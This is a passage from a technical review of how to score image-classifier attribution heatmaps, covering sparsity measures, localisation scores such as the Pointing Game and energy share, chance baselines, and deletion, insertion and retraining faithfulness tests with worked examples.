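With realistic grids the effect on Hoyer is smaller. Copying each cell into a 2 by 2 block, which turns a 7 by 7 map into a 14 by 14 one, lowers a score of 0.70 to 0.65, but a real difference between two networks may be no larger than that. Entropy rises by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats whatever the map's size. *BEExAI* (2024) rescales entropy to run from 0 to 1, but the obvious way to do this, dividing by $\ln N$, still gives different scores before and after copying (0.53 and 0.77). Subtracting the entropy from $\ln N$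 gives the same score before and after, as the last column shows.

Researchers disagree about which way resolution biases sparseness scores. Nishankar and colleagues warn that a method with a 7 by 7 grid can score as sparser than one that works pixel by pixel merely because its regions are coarser, and they treat sparseness as a description of a method, not a mark of quality. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) predicts that low-resolution maps will score as less sparse. Both can be right, because a fine map is denser than a single coarse blob if it has speckle all over the image, but sparser if it has only a few sharp points. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports the sparsest Grad-CAM maps for VGG16, whose final grid is usually finer than ResNet-50's, so resolution could explain part of the difference between the two models.

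Scoring both maps on the coarser grid avoids the problem but removes fine detail that may be of interest. A 4 by 4 checkerboard of zeros and ones has a Gini index of 0.5, but averaging it down to 2 by 2 makes it uniform, with an index of 0. One can therefore report the score at several scales, as *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) did for CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Versions of CLIP trained to resist adversarial changes differed from the standard version mainly in how much their attribution maps changed as the grid became coarser.

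### Upsampling, thresholds and signs

Bilinear interpolation, used to enlarge a heatmap for plotting, fills new cells with weighted averages of their neighbours. When the enlargement is by a whole number and each original cell keeps the same total weight, as in the last row of the table, this works like a series of Robin Hood transfers, so it can lower the Gini index but not raise it. Interpolation also removes most exact zeros, whose share in the example falls from one in four to one in sixteen. It is therefore better to score the original grid than the enlarged picture.

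Tanh units and gradient maps rarely produce exact zeros, so researchers often count values below a threshold instead. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), a study of networks that play video games, reports that the share of pixels below 0.1 on a normalised gradient map rose from about 0.72 to 0.82 as the input grew from 64 to 112 pixels wide, and concludes that the network concentrates on a smaller part of the picture. This is plausible, but the share also depends on the map's brightest pixel. On the map (0, 1, 1, 6), one value in four lies below a tenth of the maximum. Doubling the peak to 12 puts both 1s below the threshold and raises the share from 25% to 75%, while Gini rises only from 0.56 to 0.64.

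Cutting off high values lowers the Gini index instead. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* clamps attributions to between −1 and 1 before scoring. Without rescaling first, this would turn the map (0, 1, 1, 6) into (0, 1, 1, 1) and reduce its Gini index to 0.25.

How negative values are handled matters just as much. The signed map used earlier, with values −4, 0, 1 and 3, has a Gini index of 0.44 with absolute values, 0.63 with the negative value set to zero, and 0.34 with the map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Taking absolute values also turns noise around zero into a positive background, which makes a noisy map look denser.

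### Smoothness

People who call a heatmap "clean" may mean that it is smooth, not that it is concentrated. All the scores above except effective complexity stay the same if one shuffles the positions of a map, so they can't tell one compact blob from the same values scattered as speckle. Cohen and Gilmore measure smoothness with the low-frequency power ratio. They subtract the map's mean and use a Fourier transform to split what remains into wave patterns, from broad to fine. With $P_{ij}$ for the power of each pattern and $r(i,j)$ for its frequency relative to the highest one,

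$$\mathrm{LFPR}(\rho) = \frac{\sum_{r(i,j)\le\rho} P_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}}$$

With their cutoff of $\rho = 0.25$ on a 28 by 28 map, the ratio is the share of power in patterns that repeat at most about five times across the map. When they added the lateral rule to their fully connected networks for handwritten digits, the ratio for activation maps rose from 0.09 to 0.96.

A high ratio doesn't mean that a map shows anything useful. Cohen and Gilmore also tried a rule called Day & Night, which grew the digit into a saturated region that filled most of the map. It scored 0.95, while their chosen rule, which preserved the digit's shape, scored 0.94. The two rules' maps also compressed about equally well. Cohen and Gilmore told the rules apart by looking at the maps, and later found a numerical test that supported their choice. When they applied the network's final classifier directly to the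 first hidden layer, it reached 57.5% accuracy with their rule and at most 17% with any other. The ratio is also close to meaningless for an enlarged Grad-CAM map, because interpolation makes any 7 by 7 map smooth at 224 by 224.

### Activations and contributions

A layer can have many active units while only a few contribute to a particular decision. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured the sparseness of both activations and contributions in ResNet-50. They used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each unit contributed, at each position, to the highest class score, then summed over positions to get one number per unit. They computed Hoyer sparseness over the units for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

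Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer analysed, and they became sparser with depth. Layer width is unlikely to explain the depth trend, because ResNet-50's block outputs widen from 256 to 2,048 units, which by itself would lower the Hoyer sparsity score by about 4%. Contributions were also sparser than activations in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

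Part of the difference may come from the summing. Melander and colleagues found that in early layers, the positive and negative contributions within each unit were similar in size, so they partly cancel when summed. Activations after a ReLU can't cancel because they are never negative. Cancellation can't explain the whole difference, though, because the contribution maps were also sparser over positions before any summing.

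The few units with large contributions do affect the output. Melander and colleagues grouped units that tend to contribute together, then removed 2% of the units, chosen from the two groups most closely tied to the class "black widow". Accuracy on that class fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. Contributions are therefore the better way to compare how many units someone would have to examine to explain one decision in differently connected networks, though they don't measure whether a person could make sense of those units.

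### When sparse does not mean interpretable

Many studies treat sparser explanations as easier for people to understand. *Smaller is Better* (2025), which scores the maps of pruned networks, says that higher sparsity makes explanations "more comprehensible and human-friendly". *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey, links a high maximum-to-mean ratio to easier understanding. Gomez and colleagues, who introduced that ratio for saliency maps, were more cautious and left the link to be tested on people. In studies that compared sparseness with human scores, sparseness did not predict the scores.

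A heatmap's sparsity can change while the network stays the same. Gomez and colleagues sharpened one map from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, in steps without changing the order of its values. Its sparsity rose although the network's decision did not change. On a single ResNet-50 trained to recognise birds, average sparsity ranged from 4.0 to 8.5 depending on the attribution method. Comparing two networks therefore requires using the same attribution method for both.

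Designers can also build sparsity into a network. *Top-GAP* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) computes each class score from only the $k$ highest values of its map and adds a penalty that pushes the map towards zero. With $k = 64$ on a 56 by 56 map, about 2% of the positions determine the class score. A high sparsity score for such a network mostly confirms that the training worked as intended, and showing that sparsity makes the network easier to understand requires separate evidence.

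*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) also points out that a map focused on the object and one focused on a few noise pixels can get similar concentration scores. It compared five concentration measures, including Gini, with a measure of noise on six attribution methods and six networks, and none ranked the methods in the same order as the noise measure. Effective complexity in its original form partly avoids this problem, because fixing a few irrelevant pixels would not keep the prediction stable.

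Conversely, a correct map may be dense. If a satellite image shows only forest, the evidence for "forest" fills the picture. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) found that sparseness and entropy metrics penalise accurate maps of such scenes, even when a person could read them easily. Sparsity comparisons are fairer on images whose objects take up a similar share of the frame. Plain backgrounds can also raise sparsity scores. On handwritten digits, the black background gives even an ordinary network's attribution maps a high Gini index, so Chalasani and colleagues report the increase over a baseline network instead of the raw score.

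A high score over images means that a single unit responds rarely, but it doesn't show what the images it responds to have in common. Two units that each fire on 1% of images can have the same score even if one fires only on fish and the other fires on an equal mix of fish and buses.

A ReLU unit that never fires has 100% zeros. Its Gini, Hoyer and entropy scores are undefined because they divide by a total of zero, but code that adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid this returns a Gini index of 1. A tanh unit stuck at the same non-zero value on every image is just as uninformative, but gets a Gini index of 0, the lowest possible. Such units can dominate a layer's average, and they were the large majority of units in Cohen and Gilmore's plain fully connected networks. Before averaging, one should therefore exclude every unit whose output does not vary between images and report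 how many there were.

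## Score whether the heatmap falls on the object

Most sparsity scores stay the same when a heatmap's bright spot moves from a bird to the sky behind it. Localisation scores account for position by comparing the map with an annotation, either a box around the object or a mask of its exact pixels. They work on both attribution maps and activation maps, such as the summed responses that Park and colleagues plotted.

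### Peak, share and overlap

The simplest score is the Pointing Game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced. One takes an image that contains, say, a dog, computes the attribution map for "dog" and finds its highest point. If that point lies on any annotated dog it counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss. The accuracy for each class is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits} + \#\text{misses}}$$

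and the final score is the average over classes. Because the experimenter supplies the correct label, a network can score well on images that it misclassifies. The original version also accepts points up to 15 pixels outside the object, to be fair to coarse maps. Selvaraju and colleagues extended the game to the network's five most likely classes and let a map reject a class if its maximum stays below a threshold, so that the score also covers classes that are not in the picture.

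A single pixel decides each round, which is why Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call the rule "extremely loose". The energy-based Pointing Game, from *Score-CAM* (2019), uses the whole map. Write $L^+_{ij}$ for the map with negative values set to zero, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere:

$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,L^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} L^+_{ij}}$$

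This is the share of the map's total that falls on the object. If a picture contains several dogs, $M$ should cover all of them, as it does in *How to Probe* (2025).

Intersection over union (IoU) also penalises a map for leaving part of the object dark. One keeps the set $S$ of positions whose value exceeds a fraction $\tau$ of the maximum and compares it with the object $M$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap M|}{|S \cup M|}$$

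When the annotation is a box, researchers usually turn the heatmap into a box too. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a common method, which keeps values above 20% of the maximum and draws a box around the largest connected region. An IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated box usually counts as a success. *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes a stricter measure, MaxBoxAccV2, which averages the success rates at IoU cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

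These scores can disagree even on tiny maps. Suppose that the object fills the four central cells of a 4 by 4 grid, a quarter of the image, and that two networks give these maps:

$$\text{sharp}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0\\1&8&3&0\\1&2&1&0\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{hazy}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&4&3&1\\1&3&3&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Score | Sharp map | Hazy map |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | Hit | Hit |
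| Energy share | 14/20 = 0.70 | 13/25 = 0.52 |
| IoU above half the maximum | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| IoU above 20% of the maximum | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/16 = 0.25 |

With the threshold at half the maximum, only one cell of the sharp map remains, while the hazy map matches the object perfectly. Lowering the threshold to 20% also includes the haze, so the hazy map scores no better than marking the entire image.

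Real maps show the same pattern. Excitation Backprop, the attribution method from the 2016 paper, has a contrastive version that subtracts the evidence against a class. On GoogLeNet, this version scored highest in the Pointing Game but failed to box the main object correctly in 57.0% of images, against 38.7% for the plain version. It tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for pointing but not for drawing a box. The single-layer maps from *SVD-Fusion CAM* put a median of 79.0% of their total inside the box on ordinary photographs, against 71.2% for Grad-CAM, but had a lower IoU at half the maximum (29.0% against 37.8%). The objects filled 44% of the picture on average, which favours diffuse maps.

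Researchers can also tune the threshold. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers had used annotated locations to choose settings for methods that are supposed to learn location from class labels alone. Under a common protocol, the five newest methods were not much better than the original class activation mapping. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) reports a significant drop in localisation when researchers choose the model and threshold without annotated boxes. Tuning the threshold for only one of two networks could by itself produce a gap between their scores. Researchers should therefore fix the threshold in advance or report results over a range of thresholds for both networks.

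### Tiled images

In the grid test, one tiles several images of different classes into a mosaic of $n$ by $n$ cells and asks for the attribution map of one class at a time. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) scores the map by the share of positive attribution in the correct cell. With $x_i$ for the cell that holds the target class:

$$G_i = \frac{\sum_{p\in x_i} L^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n^2}\sum_{p\in x_j} L^+(p)}$$

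A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores $1/n^2$ on an $n$ by $n$ mosaic, which is 0.25 for a 2 by 2 mosaic and 0.11 for a 3 by 3 one.

If one scores every class in the mosaic, a map that ignores the class averages exactly $1/n^2$, because it is the same for every target and its shares over the cells add up to 1. A centred blob or an edge detector therefore scores no higher than this floor, however sensible it looks. The test also needs no hand-drawn annotations.

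The weakness of this test is that every cell can influence the class score. The 2022 paper shows a mosaic containing two dogs of different breeds, where features of the lower dog affected the score for the upper dog's breed, so attribution on the lower dog may be correct even though it looks like an error. Using only images that the network classifies confidently makes this less likely, but it doesn't help when classes share low-level features. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) also uses a variant called DiFull, which cuts the connections between a class score and the other cells, so any attribution to those cells must be wrong. DiFull is therefore a better test of attribution methods, but it changes the network's connections, which is a drawback when the goal is to compare networks with different connections.

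### Images with known evidence

Rendered images come closer than photographs to showing the evidence itself, because whoever writes the program decides what distinguishes the classes.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) presents a benchmark in which a network answers 39,761 simple and 100,000 complex questions about artificial scenes of simple solid shapes. The program that generates the scenes also produces masks of the objects each question concerns. The paper's relevance mass accuracy is the same measure as the energy share. The paper also introduces relevance rank accuracy, which selects as many of the map's highest-valued pixels as there are pixels in the mask and reports the fraction that lie inside it. This depends only on the order of the values, so a few extreme pixels can't dominate the result.

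*FunnyBirds* (2023) is closer to ordinary classification. It has 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species, which differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. Each image comes with a mask for every part. The renderer can also produce the same bird without its beak, so one can measure how much the class score depends on the beak rather than assuming that it does.

The annotations on Tjoa and Guan's artificial cell images distinguish the features that identify a cell's class from the rest of the cell. For example, two of the ten classes are round cells that differ only in a bar across the middle, and the annotation gives the bar a higher value than the rest of the cell. A heatmap that covers the cell evenly shows where the cell is but doesn't single out the bar. Tjoa and Guan trained AlexNet, VGG and ResNet34 on these images, but the images were 512 pixels wide for ResNet34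 and 224 for the other two. Any difference between ResNet34's scores and the others' could therefore come from resolution.

Rendered images are useful for comparing connectivity because researchers can put objects anywhere in the frame and can usually train several seeds of each design. But the results concern networks trained on an artificial task, not the ImageNet networks that people usually want to compare. Rendered scenes also have few of the cues that surround real objects, such as the water around a boat, so two designs that differ in how much they rely on such cues may look alike on these benchmarks. Even a constructed mask can include features that a network doesn't use. If two species differ in both beak and tail, a network can tell them apart by the tail alone, and a map that leaves the beak dark is then correct.

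### Chance floors

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the frame. In the original Pointing Game experiments, pointing at the centre of every image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, scored lower on the older network CNN-S, at 68.1%. On COCO, whose scenes are more crowded, the centre point scored only 27.7%. The experiments therefore also included separate results for difficult images, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object is present. On these images, the centre point scored 42.6% for VOC and 19.4% for COCO.

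The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues shows what can happen when the floor is high. It applies 13 attribution methods to eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact object masks. For the Pointing Game, the researchers replaced each mask with the smallest box around it. These boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that apply to it scored at least 0.92. The researchers computed the energy share with the exact masks, which cover 18% of the image on average, so a uniform map would get about 0.18. The table gives the Grad-CAM results for five of the networks. The last four networks in the table are or contain transformers, which combine information from distant parts of an image through a mechanism called attention.

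| Network | Pointing Game, boxes (floor about 0.6) | Energy share, exact masks (floor 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

The Pointing Game score of 0.98 is only 1.6 times its floor, and the highest possible score is 1.64 times the floor. The energy share of 0.58 is 3.2 times its floor, but 42% of the map's total still lies off the object. The order of the networks also depends on the score, since Swin-B is ahead of ResNet-50 in the Pointing Game and behind it on the energy share. The energy share uses the entire map instead of its peak, and exact masks instead of boxes, so the table can't show how much of the drop in score comes from each change.

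Dividing the energy share by the fraction of the image that the object covers gives a score that *SVD-Fusion CAM* calls lift:

$$\mathrm{lift} = \frac{\mathrm{EPG}}{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\text{object area}}{\text{image area}}$$

A uniform map has a lift of 1, and a map entirely on the object has a lift of $1/a$, where $a$ is the fraction of the picture the object fills. The maximum is therefore about 2.25 for an object that fills 44% of the picture and 20 for one that fills 5%. This makes lift suitable for comparing two networks on the same images, but much less so for comparing results between datasets. *Score-CAM* dealt with the same problem by leaving out images whose object fills more than half the frame.

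A random or uniform map can also be too easy a baseline. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested attribution maps for a network that detects AI-generated and AI-edited photographs, with the edited region as the target. On 200 edited photographs, the best attribution method that produced a usable map for every photograph scored 0.605 in the Pointing Game. A random map scored only 0.075 and a centred blob 0.560, but a map of the picture's edges, made without using the network, scored 0.650.

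They credit a method only if it beats the strongest of these trivial maps on the same images and the confidence interval for its advantage lies above zero. The same rule suits a comparison of two wirings. If neither network's maps beat the centred blob, the gap between them is hard to interpret, even if statistically significant. Untrained copies of both networks are again a useful baseline, because a design may favour the centre of the image before training.

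### Small objects on coarse grids

An object that covers a fraction $a$ of the image takes up about $aHW$ cells of a map with $H$ by $W$ positions. An object covering 4% of the image takes up about eight cells on VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid but only two on ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid. After bilinear enlargement, the highest point of a map lies at the centre of a cell, so a small object between cell centres can't score a hit. *SVD-Fusion CAM* argues that an object has to span about two cells in each direction, or four in total, to be reasonably safe from this. In its brain scans, pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.9 cells on an 8 by 8 grid. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside them in 1.3% of cases, about as often as a random point would.

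Coarse maps can also have an advantage. Quantus, a widely used library for scoring attribution maps, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest value lies on the object. Some methods give a whole patch one value, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie. When *Playing the network backward* picked one of the tied pixels at random, LIME and KernelSHAP lost most of their advantage. The leading methods' scores also moved closer together when the paper averaged every map over the same 16×16-pixel cells. To compare two networks with different grids, one should likewise score both on the coarser grid, break ties at random and report scores separately for small and large objects.

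### When the evidence lies outside the object

If a network recognises boats partly by the water around them, its attribution map should mark the water. That map would be faithful, meaning that it agrees with what changes the network's output, but it would get a poor localisation score because the water lies outside the boat's mask. Better masks don't solve this problem, since they still show where the boat is rather than what the network used to recognise it.

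*SVD-Fusion CAM* provides a possible example from medical images. Two kinds of brain tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, take up a similar number of grid cells (2.5 and 3.0), yet Grad-CAM's median lift was 1.30 for gliomas and 3.01 for meningiomas. The paper suggests that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly by changes in the surrounding tissue, since these tumours have indistinct margins. It does not test this by altering that tissue, so Grad-CAM may instead have worked less well on gliomas.

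Localisation can also improve without a clear gain in faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained ResNet-50 to identify three types of brain tumour, with and without an extra training objective. The objective rewards the network when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan matches the original scan's map after the same flip or crop. It does not use the tumour masks.

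| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing Game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |

Both localisation scores rose for all three tumour types. But of three faithfulness tests that alter the image and record the class score, results improved on one, worsened on another and stayed the same on the third. Earlier work had also shown that information outside the tumour, including cues from the choice of scan slice, can be used to predict the tumour type in this dataset. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate even though less than 6% of the map fell on the tumour.

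Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure and report localisation and faithfulness separately. Their experiment used only one dataset, one architecture, one attribution method and one seed, and it doesn't prove that the extra objective left faithfulness unchanged. It does show that one can't infer faithfulness from localisation. If two networks are connected differently, a higher localisation score for one could mean that it relies less on context, or only that Grad-CAM suits its design better.

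### Rankings that depend on the attribution method

Nishankar and colleagues measured how similarly attribution methods rank on different networks, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The Pointing Game rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 across all pairs of the eight networks (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was only 0.17. How well a method localises on one network is therefore a poor predictor of how well it localises on another.

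ResNet-50 is the only purely convolutional network in that benchmark, so the correlation might be higher among plain, residual and dense networks. Nishankar and colleagues also acknowledge that their design doesn't separate the effects of architecture and capacity. Capacity could matter considerably, since Grad-CAM scored 0.70 in the Pointing Game on the EfficientViT with 9 million parameters and 0.55 on the one with 24 million.

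The ranking of networks can also change with the attribution method. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) examined concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict the class from those features alone. They trained six variants on the same ResNet-50 backbone, with three seeds each, and computed the energy share on the annotated region for each feature. The table shows the averages for a dataset of bird photographs. The attribution method Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient.

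| Model | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 0.403 | 0.676 | 0.288 |
| AR-CBM | 0.376 | 0.646 | 0.271 |
| SCBM-A | 0.371 | 0.684 | 0.293 |
| SCBM-G | 0.344 | 0.663 | 0.258 |
| CBM | 0.280 | 0.652 | 0.219 |
| MCBM | 0.260 | 0.525 | 0.293 |

MCBM ranks last with Grad-CAM, just behind CBM, but ties for first with Input×Gradient. The correlation between those two rankings is −0.03. Averaged over the three pairs of attribution methods, the correlation is 0.16 on the bird dataset, 0.62 on a second dataset and 0.10 on a third. Correlations over six models are imprecise, and the models' scores on the third dataset were so close that noise may explain part of the reordering. Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight-randomisation test, so one might discount its ranking, but the Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient rankings would still disagree.

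The six models share a backbone, but the same problem appears between networks with different wiring. The original Pointing Game experiments compared two plain networks, CNN-S and VGG16, with GoogLeNet, which has parallel branches. The COCO results were as follows:

| Attribution method | CNN-S | VGG16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.7% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Plain gradient | 38.7% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
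| Deconvolution | 36.4% | 38.6% | 35.7% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 43.0% | 49.6% | 53.8% |

GoogLeNet is the best of the three with plain gradients and with contrastive Excitation Backprop, but the worst with deconvolution, a method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Someone who used only deconvolution would conclude that parallel branches make localisation worse. For Excitation Backprop, the researchers chose a different layer for each network based on results on separate images, so part of GoogLeNet's lead in the last row could come from that choice.

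A claim that one wiring localises better should therefore hold for several attribution methods that all pass the weight-randomisation test on both networks. If the methods disagree, one should report the disagreement, because an average would depend on which methods were included. Raw activation maps avoid this problem because they don't require an attribution method. They can show whether a lateral network's response shifts towards the object as the network loops, but not whether its class score depends on the object.

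## Test whether the heatmap reflects what the network uses

To find out what a class score depends on, one has to change the image and run the network again. Faithfulness tests do this by altering the regions that a heatmap marks as important and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Unlike localisation scores, they need no annotated objects and don't penalise a map for marking background that the network uses. They work on any map that ranks the regions of an image, including the summed activation maps from Park and colleagues' lateral network.

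### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test covers the image part by part, for example with black, in order from the highest value on the heatmap to the lowest. After each step, it records the network's score for its original prediction. The deletion curve plots this score against the share of the image covered. If the heatmap is faithful, the score falls early, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the parts with the highest values first, so a large area is good.

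Suppose an image has four patches and the map ranks them A, B, C, D. The table gives the probability of the predicted class at each step.

| Share covered or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Deletion, D first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, A first | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

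The area comes from the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines. For the first row,

$$\text{area} = 0.25\left(\tfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + \tfrac{0.1}{2}\right) = 0.35$$

A map with the opposite ranking would get 0.70, which is worse. The insertion row is the second row read backwards, because restoring only A to a blank image gives the same picture as covering D, C and B. Some researchers therefore run deletion by covering the least relevant pixels first. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) does this and counts a large area as good, so readers need to check the direction before comparing published deletion scores.

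Real curves have many more points. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) removes 1% of the pixels at a time from ordinary photographs, which gives 101 points. For very large images it starts with much smaller steps, because the relevant evidence may fill less than 0.01% of the picture and would disappear in a first step of 1%.

The deletion and insertion areas depend only on the order of the map's values. Gomez and colleagues produced sharpened versions of one Score-CAM map that looked quite different but had the same two areas. To test the values, they also correlated the map's value at each step with the change in the class score. For six kinds of map on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise birds, the correlations were between 0.31 and 0.57 for deletion but slightly negative for insertion, so the values seemed informative only in the deletion test.

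### Unfamiliar images and fill-in values

If half of a photograph is blacked out, the network's class score may fall because evidence is missing or because the image is unlike the photographs used in training. Gomez and colleagues compared the bird network's internal representations of altered and unaltered images. With 40% of the image masked, the representations were already far from those of normal photographs. Blurring shifted them less.

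Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, used an automatic detector to separate altered images from normal ones. It scored 0.90 for deletion and insertion images on ResNet-50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When Zhu and colleagues removed pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients, the network's confidence also often rose. Kendall's tau was 0.22, where 1 means confidence falls at every step and about 0 means there is no trend.

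The colour used to cover a region can also act as evidence. If a network distinguishes black cats from white ones, painting part of a black cat black removes little evidence and may even strengthen the prediction. The same effect appears in a model with two pixels and the score $x_1 - 2x_2$. If the first pixel is white ($x_1 = 1$) and the second is black ($x_2 = 0$), the score is 1. Covering the first pixel with black lowers the score by 1, and covering the second with black changes nothing. With mid-grey (0.5), covering the first lowers the score by 0.5 and covering the second lowers it by 1. A heatmap that ranks the first pixel above the second therefore scores best when the fill-in colour is black and worst when it is grey.

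In *Back to the Baseline* (2024), Picard, Boissin and colleagues proved a similar result for linear models in general. The best deletion order depends on each pixel's weight multiplied by its value when pixels are replaced with zero, but on the weights alone when random noise is added instead. They also scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images and a range of fill-ins, including noise, single colours and local averages. The deletion ranking of the methods changed so much between fill-ins that a researcher could choose one to favour a particular method.

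The insertion ranking was more stable, but for a bad reason: about 80% of the insertion area came from images far from the training data. For deletion, about 80% of the area came from images still fairly close to that data. An earlier proposal, to subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, did not make the ranking stable either.

Picard and colleagues found no standard fill-in that both removed the evidence and kept the image similar to what the network was trained on. A generative model can paint in something realistic, but if the network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will probably replace the snow with more snow. They instead search for an image that brings the activations just before the network's final layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise, but the resulting image differs from network to network, so two designs being compared would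 be tested on differently altered pictures.

### Why the curves cannot rank two networks

Even with an ideal fill-in, the areas would not be comparable between networks, because they depend on how confident each network is. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) point out in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* that a change in calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches how often it is right, can change the score on its own.

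Suppose a network chooses between two classes and uses a final function, softmax, to turn its raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. Deleting the four patches in turn reduces the correct class's lead in logits from 4 to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. A second network is identical except that all its logits are twice as large. It makes the same decisions for the same reasons and can have the same heatmap.

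| Patches deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Second network | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The second network's map looks less faithful only because its probabilities are more extreme. Dividing each curve by its highest value, as Gomez and colleagues do, gives areas under the curves of 0.76 and 0.84. On insertion with the same fill-in, the more confident network would look better if its probabilities were higher throughout.

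Gomez and colleagues' results for two bird classifiers with built-in maps could reflect this problem. B-CNN and ProtoPNet were both 84.8% accurate, but ProtoPNet had a far worse deletion area (0.30 against 0.02) and a better insertion area (0.37 against 0.30). This would be expected if ProtoPNet stayed more confident on altered images, although differences between the maps could also explain it. Some researchers try to avoid the problem by testing only the images that each network classifies most confidently, but Hesse and colleagues object that these images may not be representative.

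### Retraining after deletion

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution, replaces a fixed share of them, starting with the highest-ranked, and trains a new network on the altered images so that they are familiar to it. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the missing pixels held information that it could not get from the remaining pixels. The original protocol repeats the training five times for each attribution method and deletion level, so testing three methods at five levels requires 75 networks per network design.

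A small drop is harder to interpret. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 until 70% of the pixels were gone. These methods may have chosen unimportant pixels, or the remaining pixels may have carried the same information. ROAR can't distinguish between these explanations, because accuracy may stay level until every redundant copy of a feature is removed.

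The mask itself can also reveal the class. If a map marks a bird exactly, deleting the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the retrained network can learn to recognise the hole. For an extreme case, take equal numbers of cats and dogs, and suppose that the maps always mark the left half of cat pictures and the right half of dog pictures. After deletion, a new network can reach 100% accuracy just by checking which half is blank. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $H$ for entropy in bits, the information that the mask gives about the class is

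$$I(C;M) = H(M) - H(M\mid C) = 1 - 0 = 1\ \text{bit}$$

which is all one needs to choose between two classes. The maps could have been perfectly faithful, yet accuracy would not fall at all.

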